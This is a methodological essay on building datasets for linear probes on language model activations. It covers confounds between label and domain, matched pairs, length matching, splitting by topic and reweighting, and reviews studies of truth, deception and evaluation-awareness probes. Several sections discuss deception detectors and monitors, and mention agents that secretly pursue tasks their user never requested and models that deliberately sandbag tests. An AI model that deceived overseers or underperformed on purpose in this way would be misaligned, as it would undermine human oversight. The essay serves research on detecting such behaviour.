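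Checking a probe against simple baselines doesn't replace crossing labels with domains, because the baselines may cover only a few aspects of format. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) compares an evaluation probe with classifiers that used only prompt length or the number of special characters. The probe's AUC was 0.816, against 0.584 for length and 0.598 for special characters, and the paper concludes that the probe had learned meaningful features instead of spurious correlations. However, format involves much more than length and special characters, and the paper also observes that the prompts the probe marked as tests were often more structured.

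The format may not have been a confound in their training data. In one of their example pairs, both texts contain the same question about being tested, answered yes in one and no in the other. The language model itself may associate structured prompts with tests, in which case a probe could respond to format even after training on perfectly matched pairs.

### Matched pairs from templates

Abdelwahab and colleagues built their datasets, for concepts such as ambition and envy, from matched pairs of texts. They started with 30,000 templates, each one to three sentences long, from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without, both keeping the template's sentence structure but changing its meaning.

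One template is "'I want the girls to understand this,' said Miss Anstice with decision." The text with ambition is "'I aim to reach a million followers this year,' announced Jake confidently." Its partner without ambition is "'I need the followers to see this,' posted Sarah with certainty." Both texts mention followers, so a probe can't use that word to tell them apart.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o one of 11 contexts for the texts, such as sports, politics or social media, and changed the context every five examples.

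Varying the context limits the influence of any one subject's wording. Abdelwahab and colleagues also removed pairs in which either text named the concept. For ambition, they excluded words with the stems "ambit" and "aspir", because a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting those words.

Vocabulary still predicted the label well. On Llama-3-8B, a probe for ambition reached 87% accuracy using the average of the initial token embeddings, which ignores word order and context. Probes on the last token's activation reached 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. Word meanings alone could therefore account for most of the improvement over guessing.

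The instructions to GPT-4o may explain this. The researchers asked for positive texts that made the concept obvious and negative texts unrelated to it or its opposite. Words about goals and effort would then occur mostly in the ambition texts. Hard negatives, such as a text about someone who has happily given up on a goal, would make these words less useful for telling the two sets apart.

The subject can also differ within a pair. In two of the five example pairs for ambition, the positive text is about start-ups, while its partner is about family albums or a museum. If this happens often, start-up vocabulary predicts ambition even though the researchers rotated the contexts. An audit should therefore check the subject of the finished text as well as the context in the prompt.

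Abdelwahab and colleagues do not describe testing on a held-out context. Their test accuracy therefore applies to new examples from the same 11 contexts, and a probe might do worse on a new context.

The researchers did apply the probes to longer texts. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences, with the concept present in only two. The ambition probe's average output was above 0.5 in those two sentences and below 0.5 elsewhere, so the probe worked on texts much longer than its training examples. But the same model wrote both the stories and the training examples, and the researchers chose the layer that tracked the stories best.

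They acknowledge that they used one model with the same prompt for all the examples, and that test accuracy may be "slightly misleading" as a result. The effect could be larger, because GPT-4o's general style cancels out across the two classes but its usual way of expressing ambition does not. If it uses the same cue in every context, changing the context does not reduce that cue's weight.

The prompt also had a positive and a negative version. If these led GPT-4o to write in slightly different styles, the style would predict the label in every context. Using several models and several prompt wordings would reduce both problems, as long as each combination of model and wording produced texts for both classes.

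### Choosing the negatives

Many datasets pair carefully written positive texts with general-purpose negatives. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of methods for detecting concepts in language models and steering the models towards them. It provides 144 training texts per concept, half of them positive, and its main version covers 500 concepts for each model layer studied.

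For each concept, GPT-4o-mini chose one of three genres: ordinary text, code or mathematics. It then wrote the positive texts by answering instructions from that genre and working the concept into its answers. The model under study, a version of Gemma-2, wrote the negative texts by answering instructions from all three genres (70% ordinary text, 15% code and 15% mathematics), without any instruction about the concept.

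Genre is a domain confound. If a concept belongs to code, all its positive texts are responses to coding instructions, but only about 15% of its negatives are. A classifier that only recognised coding tasks would be right about every positive and 85% of the negatives, for an accuracy of 92.5%. The accuracy would be the same for mathematics, and these two genres contain about a third of the concepts. For concepts in ordinary text, a classifier that only recognised the genre would be 65% accurate.

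The model that wrote each text is a second confound. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive training texts and Gemma-2 wrote all the negatives, so a classifier that could distinguish their styles could separate the two classes without using any information about the concept.

Wu and colleagues reused the negative instructions across concepts to save money. They could have removed both confounds by having the same model answer each instruction twice, once with the concept and once without it, but this would have required new negatives for every concept.

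The evaluation data did include hard negatives. GPT-4o-mini listed words related to the concept, found unrelated meanings for them, and wrote answers that used the words in those senses. For the concept "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", a text about the roots of a tree would be a hard negative. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote these texts too, a text in its style was no longer guaranteed to be positive. The training data contained no hard negatives, so the probes had no examples from which to learn to distinguish them from positive texts.

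The mean AUC on the evaluation data was 0.940 for linear probes and 0.914 for a classifier that only counted words. Wu and colleagues say that the word-count classifier uses statistical biases in generated text. These averages include both ordinary and hard negatives, so separate scores for the hard negatives would show more clearly whether the probes had learned more than vocabulary.

### Splitting by topic

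Even in a crossed dataset, a random split can inflate the score by putting texts on the same narrow topic, such as chest pain, in both the training and test data.

*CG-Probes* assigns each topic entirely to either training or testing, so no topic appears in both. The researchers collected 79,658 Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website and grouped them into 1,889 topics with clustering software. They removed irrelevant topics, then set aside 134 for the benchmark and 861 for training. The probes grade medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity from 0 to 2. They use the output of text-embedding models, which represent a whole query as one vector, instead of activations from inside a chat model.

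For the two kinds of urgency, Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote real queries to be more urgent while keeping the topic the same and the length and tone similar. When a top-grade query had no such partner, the researchers usually subtracted the average of the non-urgent queries on its topic, which also removes much of the topic's effect.

They could not make pairs for topic sensitivity, because changing how sensitive a topic is usually means changing the topic. For 82% of the sensitive queries, they subtracted the average of all the non-sensitive queries, which were mostly administrative. The results below are for real queries. Kappa is a weighted measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect.

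| | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency | Topic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-grade training queries with a matched partner | 79% | 54% | 0% |
| Variance in probe scores explained by topic | 12% | 22% | 81% |
| Kappa between probe and oncologists | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Kappa between two oncologists | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

This is not a controlled comparison of data with and without pairs. Topic sensitivity depends on the topic by definition, so even a perfect probe's scores would vary with topic. But the sensitivity probe also agreed less well with the oncologists. According to the paper, it had mainly learned to distinguish clinical queries from administrative ones, not more sensitive clinical topics from less sensitive ones. Refitting the urgency probes without matched partners would isolate the effect of the pairs.

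Pairing stops the topic from predicting the label in the training data, while splitting by topic stops wording learned from one topic from inflating the test score on that same topic. Neither tests how the probe performs on queries from a new source, because all the real queries came from one hospital's website. In the urgency dataset, the researcher would hold out a whole subject for the final test. She would choose the layer and threshold on the remaining subjects, keeping each topic on one side of the split.

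### Matching length

Urgent texts are often short, so a probe can also learn to detect length instead of urgency. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user requests. To correct this, Devbunova divided the lengths of the benchmark questions into 30 bands and sampled the same number of user requests from each band. This method, called histogram matching, produced 1,076 texts of each type with similar lengths. It also overrepresents unusually long requests, which may differ from typical ones in other ways.

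Devbunova matched only these two types. The dialogue openings were shorter than the others, and the rewritten requests were slightly longer than the benchmark questions. Short free-form texts were therefore more likely than longer ones to be evaluation prompts. This could have helped the probe trained on all four types recognise the dialogue openings.

The researcher needs to match text lengths within each domain. Suppose urgent texts average 40 words in medicine and 80 in law, while calm texts average 80 words in medicine and 40 in law. Both classes average 60 words overall, but length predicts the label within each domain. A probe could use this if the activations contain a feature for short medical texts. Matched pairs avoid the problem if both texts in each pair are the same length. Language models often miss a requested word count, so the researcher should measure the finished texts.

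### Relabelling generated texts

A language model asked for a calm text may write an urgent one. Abdelwahab and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o relabel every example using the concept's definition and kept only pairs whose texts received opposite labels. Filtering whole pairs also kept the classes balanced.

They first compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones and found agreement of 92% to 98%, depending on the concept. For ambition and envy, they had removed examples on which the four annotators disagreed too much or were unsure. GPT-4o's accuracy on the complete datasets is probably lower, since those include unclear cases.

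Abdelwahab and colleagues used the same model to write and relabel the texts, so it could have repeated its own mistakes. In *CG-Probes*, a model from a different family regraded the generated queries without seeing the intended grade. It confirmed 94% of them for medical urgency and 90% for psychological urgency, and the researchers discarded the rest.

Discarding every disputed text can remove the most useful examples. Suppose the calm medical texts consist of 100 hard negatives and 100 ordinary ones. If the labelling model relies on alarming words, it might reject 40 of the hard negatives but only two of the others. Hard negatives would then make up 38% of the remaining calm texts instead of 50%, and alarming words would predict the label better. The researcher should therefore read the disputed texts herself before deleting any.

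Disagreements between people can also reveal a gap in the definition. Two oncologists independently graded 200 queries for *CG-Probes* and disagreed about topic sensitivity on 101 of them. In 100 of these cases, they disagreed about whether an acute physical emergency makes a topic sensitive. They settled this with a single rule that physical urgency alone does not justify the highest sensitivity grade.

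### Natural and generated texts

Natural texts contain the wording, errors and ambiguity that a probe will encounter in use. But urgent and calm texts can differ in ways the researcher hasn't recorded. For example, if night staff write most of a hospital's urgent notes, a probe could learn their style. Natural examples may also be scarce. The *CG-Probes* search logs yielded only 28 real medical emergencies and two queries expressing suicidal intent.

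A language model can generate texts for every combination of domain and label, but these texts may be unrealistically easy to classify. In *CG-Probes*, baseline language models had kappas of 0.94 to 0.99 on generated queries, while two open models had kappas of 0.64 to 0.89 on real ones. The mix of grades may explain part of this gap, because most top-grade queries were generated and extreme cases are easier to recognise.

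Artefacts in generated texts can also hide a probe's reliance on a shortcut. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user requests as benchmark items, it sometimes added answers. With these answers, the probe trained on two types classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to 94–95%. The added answers had made the probe appear less dependent on format than it was.

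Using natural texts for one class and generated texts for the other is especially risky, because who wrote the text then predicts the label. The urgency pairs in *CG-Probes* come close to this, since the less urgent text is a real patient query and Gemini wrote most of the more urgent ones. Subtracting one from the other removes their shared topic but keeps any difference between Gemini's style and the patients'. The researchers generated evaluation queries with a different model family, so Gemini's particular style should not have raised the score, but features common to all machine-written text could have.

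The medical-urgency probe did about as well on real queries (kappa 0.65) as on generated ones (0.63), so its performance did not depend on generated text. It gave none of the 28 real emergencies the lowest grade, although it flagged 19.5% of 133 harmless real queries. With only 28 emergencies, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. The researchers could have controlled for style more directly by having Gemini paraphrase the less urgent queries as well, without changing their grade.

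For the urgency dataset, the researcher could treat the author as another domain and cross it with the label. In each subject, both the urgent and calm classes might have 200 texts, with 50 natural texts and 50 from each of three language models, so that neither the subject nor the author predicts the label. She would look for natural calm texts that resemble the natural urgent ones, and have each model write both texts of its own pairs. She would also set aside natural texts from other sources for the final test, much as McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on GPT-4o's messages and tested it on outside datasets.

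## Which domains should be chosen, and how many are needed?

A crossed dataset stops the domain from predicting the label, but researchers still have to choose which domains to cross. The best evidence comes from probes for truth and deception, because many groups have trained them on different data and some have compared them on the same tests. This evidence suggests that a new topic adds little if its texts express or elicit the concept in the same way as the old ones, but it doesn't establish a number of domains that is always enough. In this section, each dataset counts as a domain unless stated otherwise.

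### From one truth dataset to another

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to tell true statements from false ones, and tested them on topics held out of training. But the statements were short and similar in form, and Levinstein and Herrmann later found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of statements from the training data. Also in 2023, Marks and Tegmark compared several truth datasets, including ones about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers.

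The forum study *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) extended these comparisons to 18 datasets. It trained about 1,500 probes, using eight fitting methods and ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat. It trained each probe on 400 questions from one dataset and tested it on all the others. It defined recovered accuracy as a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset.

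From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. The highest average recovery was 92.8%, from a difference of means trained on questions about the category of an encyclopedia entry. These percentages make the probes look better than they are. If the best probe on a two-choice dataset is 90% accurate, a probe that recovers 80% of that accuracy is right 72% of the time, and guessing recovers 56%.

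The 18 datasets came from three earlier papers, each with its own prompt format. Grouping the datasets by how well probes transferred between them produced three groups, which matched the three papers. One paper's datasets included both film reviews and news articles, so the shared format may have mattered more than the subject. A researcher choosing domains might therefore gain little more from all 18 datasets than from three, one from each paper.

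### More domains or more texts?

The forum study trained each probe on a single dataset and left open whether training on several would help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained truth probes on more than 40 datasets. Adding more varied datasets significantly improved performance on new tasks and domains, while the number of texts mattered less.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, found that the number of training texts matters too. They assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in topic or kind of interaction, and labelled each for whether the model states something it believes to be false. They trained probes on between 3,000 and about 153,000 transcripts, then tested them on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a task their user hadn't requested. The AUC was still rising at the largest training size, and the best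 probe reached an AUC of 0.987.

All 28 families stayed in the training data at every size, so this experiment doesn't measure the effect of adding domains. The two findings are compatible. More texts from the same families can make a probe's weights less noisy and add variety within each family.

The 28 families are also more alike than they might seem. In 19 of them, which supply 76% of the transcripts, the researchers added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing dataset. During testing, they also added a question after each of the agent's steps. In both cases the probe read a yes-or-no answer about earlier behaviour, which may help explain why it transferred from simple conversations to agents.

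To separate the effect of more domains from the effect of more texts, a researcher could keep the total at 2,000 texts and take them from two, four or eight domains. She would test every probe on the same held-out domains and repeat the experiment with different training domains, since a lucky choice of two could beat an unlucky choice of four.

More varied data doesn't always help. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, retrained an existing deception probe on data that covered more motives for lying. Across 31 models, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) fell from 0.84 to 0.81. On Qwen 3.5 27B, balanced accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.82. They set each threshold on ordinary chat responses, so some of the loss could be due to thresholds that suited the new probes less well.

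### Variety in topic and variety in elicitation

Deception datasets can vary in what the model talks about and in what leads it to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) varied both. For the training examples, the researchers gave the model a system prompt (an instruction that sets its role) to be honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale. They trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompts, facts, layers and token positions, and calculated how much of the variation in AUC each choice explained.

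| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Token positions | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The researchers used 12 sets of about 200 facts each, but changing the set made little difference. They advise organisations to define the types of deception that concern them instead of collecting facts on many subjects, and to consider a separate probe for each type. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly reports that the types of lie in the training data substantially affect what probes detect.

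These percentages depend on how much the researchers varied each factor. All 12 sets consisted of short factual statements, while the prompts covered very different kinds of deception. Sets that differed as much as court transcripts and chat messages do might have explained more of the variation. The result shows that changing the topic adds little when the genre and format stay the same.

### Eight probes on the same test

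Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight earlier linear probes, one of them in two versions. They asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice. The models gave true answers as a helpful assistant and false answers when playing a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

In the original test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so the system prompt alone predicted the label. The researchers then put both answers after the character's prompt, which removed this shortcut. The table gives the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

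| Training data | Original prompts | Same prompt for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities and translations, outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| The same statements within a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or to be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 |
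| Honest and deceptive answers about cities, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| 129,776 true and false replies, paired in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes and no | 0.196 | 0.655 |

Dataset size explains some of the differences, since neither probe trained on a single question worked well. But when both answers had the same prompt, the probe trained on the largest dataset scored only 0.901, compared with 0.885 for the probe trained on statements about two topics. The probes whose scores fell most had learned from data in which the system prompt predicted the label. In the largest dataset, a true and a false reply shared the same system prompt, and that probe's score barely fell.

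Composition doesn't explain everything either. The third and fourth rows use almost the same training data, yet one probe fell to 0.438 and the other to 0.824. The probes differed in fitting method and layer, among other things. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on two topics within a chat fell to 0.215, while the probe with the largest dataset scored 0.955. Retraining the higher-scoring probe on a small random part of its data would show how much its score depends on dataset size.

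Von Klinski and colleagues also tested whether the probes confused honesty with obedience. In one example, the system prompt required an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 was "(13)", which broke the rule, and the false answer was "[11]", which followed it. On Llama, every earlier probe except the last one in the table scored below 0.5. The probe with 129,776 training texts scored 0.032, so it almost always ranked false answers that followed instructions as more honest than true answers that broke them. The same data gave 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B, so the problem also depends on the model.

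The researchers then built their own training set from the statements about cities and translations, plus questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told in the system prompt always to answer "No" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O, where the honest answer is "Yes". Adding these questions raised the AUC, measured with the same prompt for both answers, from 0.885 to 0.975. Adding chemical elements as a third topic raised it only to 0.976.

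Adding a third topic of short factual statements was a small change, and the score had little room to improve. Even so, changing the relation between honesty and obedience had a much larger effect in this comparison than changing the subject. A researcher adding a third domain should look for one that breaks a pattern the first two share.

### Transfer between kinds of deception

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on datasets of three kinds of deception: false answers given on instruction, deception by a character in a role-play, and statements that contradict what the model appears to believe. Kumar then tested each probe on the other two datasets. The table gives the AUCs for two sizes of Gemma 3.

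| Model | Training data | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Instructed lies | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| 4B | Role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| 4B | Contradicted beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.00 |
| 27B | Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| 27B | Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| 27B | Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

On the 4B model, probes trained on role-play transferred well to both of the other domains, but probes trained on either of those did not transfer well to role-play. Transfer can be much better in one direction than in the other, so researchers should measure both.

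A particularly good domain to add is one where the current probe usually ranks honest examples as more deceptive than deceptive ones. An AUC of 0.147, which indicates this kind of reversal, is more informative than one of 0.5. It would become 0.853 if the probe's sign were reversed, so some feature must predict deception in one dataset and honesty in the other. Training on both datasets would make that feature less useful.

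Kumar tested whether the choice of layer had caused the poor transfer by retraining the 12B and 27B probes at the layer that worked best on the target dataset. The average AUC didn't improve. But Kumar gives a starting average of 0.602 for the 27B model, while the six transfer scores in the table average 0.418, so the correct baseline for the retrained probes is unclear.

Kumar also varied the style of the training texts by having the model answer like a pirate, a formal academic, a robot or a poet. Kumar then tested the probe on four unseen styles: Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic. Its mean AUC was 0.979 with the 4B model and 0.983 with the 27B model, compared with 0.916 and 0.921 for probes trained without the extra styles.

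The change of layer accounts for most of this improvement, which the paper presents as a recovery from complete failure. An earlier 27B probe averaged only 0.485 across all eight styles, but it read layer 27, and the later probes read layer 34. At layer 34, a probe without any extra styles already scored 0.921 on the unseen styles, and the extra styles added about 0.06.

A domain includes register, so style is one aspect of a domain. This experiment is therefore evidence that varied register helps probes with new registers, but not with new subjects or new kinds of deception, because all eight styles used factual questions and the same contrast between honest and deceptive instructions. The probes may also have detected the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite that instruction, and the probes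 separated these examples from honest answers just as well as they separated real lies.

### The domain is the unit of evidence

Suppose a researcher holds out each of five domains in turn and gets AUCs of 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.61. The mean is 0.86 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so the standard error of the mean is 0.141/√5 = 0.063. With five values, a 95% t-interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, or about ±0.18, so the average AUC over all similar domains could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.

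More texts from the same domains would hardly narrow this interval. With 100 positive and 100 negative texts per domain, the choice of texts gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.03. Unlimited texts would remove that error, but would narrow the interval only from ±0.175 to ±0.172. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between domains, and only more domains can reduce it.

How many domains she needs depends on the size of those differences. For an interval of ±0.05, she would need about 33 domains if the standard deviation stayed at 0.14, but only seven if it were 0.05. The calculation assumes that she drew the domains at random from those where she will use the probe. Most researchers use whatever domains are available, so the true uncertainty is usually larger.

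The mean also hides the domain with an AUC of 0.61, where the probe is almost useless. A report should therefore give the score for every domain and point out the worst. The persona test shows why, if each of its 15 characters counts as a domain. On Gemma 3 27B, von Klinski and colleagues' own probe had a mean AUC of 0.900 (interval about ±0.04) when both answers had the same prompt. Its AUC was 0.999 for the astrologer but 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

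A probe can score lower on a new domain than on any of the tested ones. If the new domain is as likely as any other to be the hardest, the chance that it scores below all K tested domains is 1/(K + 1). With five tested domains, this chance is one in six, and with 19 it is one in 20. For the same reason, the worst score from 20 domains will usually be lower than the worst from five, so researchers should compare two probes only on the same domains.

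The best way to compare two probes is to subtract their scores within each domain before averaging, because a hard domain tends to lower both scores. In Kumar's test with the 4B model, the extra styles raised the AUC on the four unseen styles by 0.112, 0.001, 0.007 and 0.132. The mean gain is 0.063, with an interval of about ±0.11, so four styles are too few to establish the average gain. Two of the styles barely improved, but the probes without extra styles already scored at least 0.98 on them, which left little room for improvement.

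### A theoretical number of domains

A theorem gives an exact number of domains, though for a special training method called invariant risk minimisation. This method looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain. It is meant to reject features such as hospital wording, which would need different weights in different domains.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed when this works. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1, and each text has two sets of hidden features:

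z_c = y·μ_c + noise, and z_e = y·μ_e + noise.

The average μ_c is the same in every domain, so z_c contains the features that always indicate the concept in the same way. The average μ_e changes between domains, so z_e contains the domain-dependent cues. The classifier's input is a mixture of z_c and z_e. If the mixture is linear and z_e contains d_e features, the method is guaranteed to reject all the domain-dependent cues only when there are more than d_e domains. With d_e domains or fewer, it generally favors a solution that uses some of these cues, because this lowers training error.

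An example with two cues shows why. Suppose exclamation marks indicate urgency with strength 2 in hospital notes and 1 in emails, while capital letters do so with strength 1 in hospital notes and 2 in emails. The noise is the same everywhere. Each cue differs in strength between the two domains, but their sum has strength 3 in both. The same weight for the sum is therefore best in both domains, so the method has no basis for rejecting it. In a third domain, chat messages, exclamation marks have strength 1 and capital letters have strength 0. The sum has strength 1 there, and no other weighted combination is equally strong in all three domains, so three domains are enough for two cues.

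A researcher can't use the theorem to decide how many domains to collect, mainly because she doesn't know d_e. If 100 independent cues depended on the domain, she would need 101 domains. The proof also assumes unlimited texts from each domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method is extremely fragile when the data are only a sample. The method's practical linear version can fail even on very simple problems.

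Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if the mixture isn't linear, a solution can look almost perfect in training and still rely on domain-dependent cues in a new domain. Ruling this out requires training domains that cover roughly the whole range of possible domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should then do just as well.

The theorem is also stricter than most uses require, because it guarantees good performance in any new domain, even one where every cue has reversed its meaning. A monitor for office email doesn't need that guarantee, so fewer domains may be enough. But the guarantee doesn't apply to a probe fitted by ordinary logistic regression, however many domains it is trained on.

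### Why five medical specialties can count as one domain

In the additive model, K balanced domains reduce each domain's own cue to 1/K of its weight, assuming the cues are unrelated. Texts from cardiology, neurology, surgery, paediatrics and emergency medicine probably express urgency in similar words, so averaging across these domains won't reduce their cues much.

Suppose the cues of any two domains have a cosine similarity of ρ. K domains then weaken the cues only as much as

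K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)·ρ)

unrelated domains would. With five specialties and a similarity of 0.8, K_eff is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more specialties can never raise it above 1/0.8 = 1.25.

The table applies this to the earlier example, using invented similarities, a concept of length 1 and cues of length 2. The urgent line in a recipe scores 1, so the probe detects it only if the threshold is below 1.

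| Five training domains | Similarity of cues | Effective number | Threshold | Urgent line in a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialties | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Missed |
| Emergency services and hospitals | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | Missed |
| Domains with unrelated cues | 0 | 5 | 0.9 | Detected |

The five specialties may still be a good choice for a probe that will be used only on hospital notes. An urgent note from a sixth specialty would share most of the cue and score 4.2, far above the threshold. So the number of domains needed depends on how much the texts will vary when the probe is in use.

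### Measuring the distance between domains

Nobody can observe ρ directly, but several methods can find domains that are too similar. One is to measure how much their vocabularies overlap. This involves taking equal-sized samples from two domains, listing the 1,000 most common content words in each, and dividing the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. If cardiology and neurology share 600 words, their overlap is 600/1,400, or 43%. If cardiology and sport share 150, theirs is 150/1,850, or 8%. The samples must be the same size because rare words appear only in larger ones.

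Another option is to train a classifier to identify the domain from the activations. With five domains of equal size, guessing is right 20% of the time, so an accuracy of 25% would show that the domains hardly differ. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because a classifier could tell cardiology from neurology perfectly by the words "heart" and "brain" even if doctors in both write "stat" when something is urgent.

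The researcher can approximate ρ more closely by computing each word's log-odds with urgency within each domain, then correlating these values between domains. A high correlation means that the same words indicate urgency in both domains. She still has to look at the words, because some, such as "immediately", may be legitimate signs of urgency.

If every domain contains both classes, she can also train a probe on each domain and test it on all the others, as the forum study and Kumar did. Domains whose probes work well on each other's data but badly elsewhere probably share cues, and she can count them as one group. This method also detects shared formats, which is how the forum study found its three groups.

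### Choosing domains for urgency

The domains should differ in vocabulary, genre and format all at once. In the selection below for the urgency dataset, each domain has its own subject and kind of text.

| Domain | Genre and format | Urgent example | Calm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital handovers | Abbreviated notes | A patient is getting worse | A discharge is on schedule |
| Letters to a law centre | Personal letters | An eviction hearing is tomorrow morning | A tenant asks about next year's lease |
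| Bank support | Short chat messages | Someone is emptying a customer's account | A customer wants a new card design |
| Mountain rescue | Transcribed radio speech | A climber is losing blood | A team reports that its exercise is over |
| Software faults | Forms with fixed fields | A server is deleting records | A help page has a spelling mistake |

Because subject, genre and format all change together, a low score on held-out bank chats wouldn't show which of them caused it. To find out, she could add bank letters or medical chats. Changing all three together matters less for training the probe, as long as the dataset is crossed.

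The concept should also occur naturally in each domain. Love poems would add unusual vocabulary, but few are urgent, and urgent poems written for the dataset would probably be odd in ways that calm ones were not. Kumar had a similar problem with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The models rarely sandbagged when instructed to, so Kumar had to leave that dataset out.

Finally, at least some domains should resemble the texts the probe will be used on. Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe, trained on simple facts, had a mean AUC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. When they trained probes on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that advantage must come from shortcuts within each dataset, but the gap shows how much worse a probe can do when its training data look nothing like the texts it is used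 on.

The researcher can check this resemblance without urgency labels by training a domain classifier to distinguish her dataset from a sample of the texts that the probe will monitor. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the dataset covers those texts well. If it succeeds easily, she can read the monitored texts it identifies most confidently and look for a domain like them. She should then keep one source of such texts out of training, because a good score on a domain she chose to correct a weakness no longer shows how the probe will do on a new one.

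## Can the domain signal be removed after the data are collected?

In this section, a domain is any group of texts that a researcher can identify, such as texts on one subject or from one source dataset. A researcher with an uncrossed dataset can try to correct it by giving the texts different weights, training the classifier so that it can't use the domain, or removing from the activations the directions that identify the domain. These methods can correct uneven proportions. But if she has no calm hospital notes, she can't use any of them to learn how a calm hospital note differs from an urgent one.

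### Reweighting

Reweighting makes some texts count more than others when she fits the probe. A text with label y from domain d gets the weight

P(y)·P(d) / P(y, d).

The denominator is the share of texts that have this label and come from this domain. The numerator is what that share would be if label and domain were independent.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts, half from domain A and half from domain B. In A, 90% of the texts are positive, compared with 10% in B.

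| Group | Texts | Weight of each text | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, A | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Negative, A | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Positive, B | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Negative, B | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |

Each domain now supplies half the weight in each class, so the domain term in the additive model vanishes.

Weighting makes the probe noisier, because 100 of the texts carry half the total weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000²/2,778, or about 360, so the weighted averages are about as noisy as averages over 360 equally weighted texts. Deleting texts until each group had 50 would leave only 200.

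With two equally sized domains and two equally sized classes, the effective sample size is n(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between label and domain. For 1,000 texts, a 90/10 split gives r = 0.8 and an effective sample size of 360. A 99/1 split gives r = 0.98 and an effective sample size of about 40. Each of the two small groups then has five texts, and one labelling error there has as much influence as 99 errors in a large group.

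If a domain contains only one class, reweighting can't add examples of the other. For the hospital notes and recipes, the formula gives every text the same weight, 0.5 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.5, so the fitted probe doesn't change.

Reweighting can also have little effect when the probe fits its training data perfectly. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 numbers per activation, some linear boundary will almost always separate the classes. If training continues long enough, logistic regression then approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which does not depend on the texts' weights. To preserve the effect of reweighting, she can penalise the probe's large coefficients or stop training early.

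### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the representation instead of the texts' weights. A network called the encoder turns each text into a vector. One classifier predicts the label from this vector, and another, the adversary, predicts the domain. The researcher trains the encoder to lower the label classifier's error and raise the adversary's. A linear probe on fixed activations has no encoder to adjust, so the researcher has to insert a trainable layer before the probe.

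In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues applied an early version of this to inferring a writer's native language from English prose. One dataset had about 260,000 training posts by native speakers of ten languages, from Europe-related forums on Reddit. A standard classifier identified the writer's native language in 52.5% of new posts from these forums, but in only 25.7% of posts by such writers in unrelated forums. The words most associated with each language were mostly topical, such as "sauna" for Finnish and "brexit" for English.

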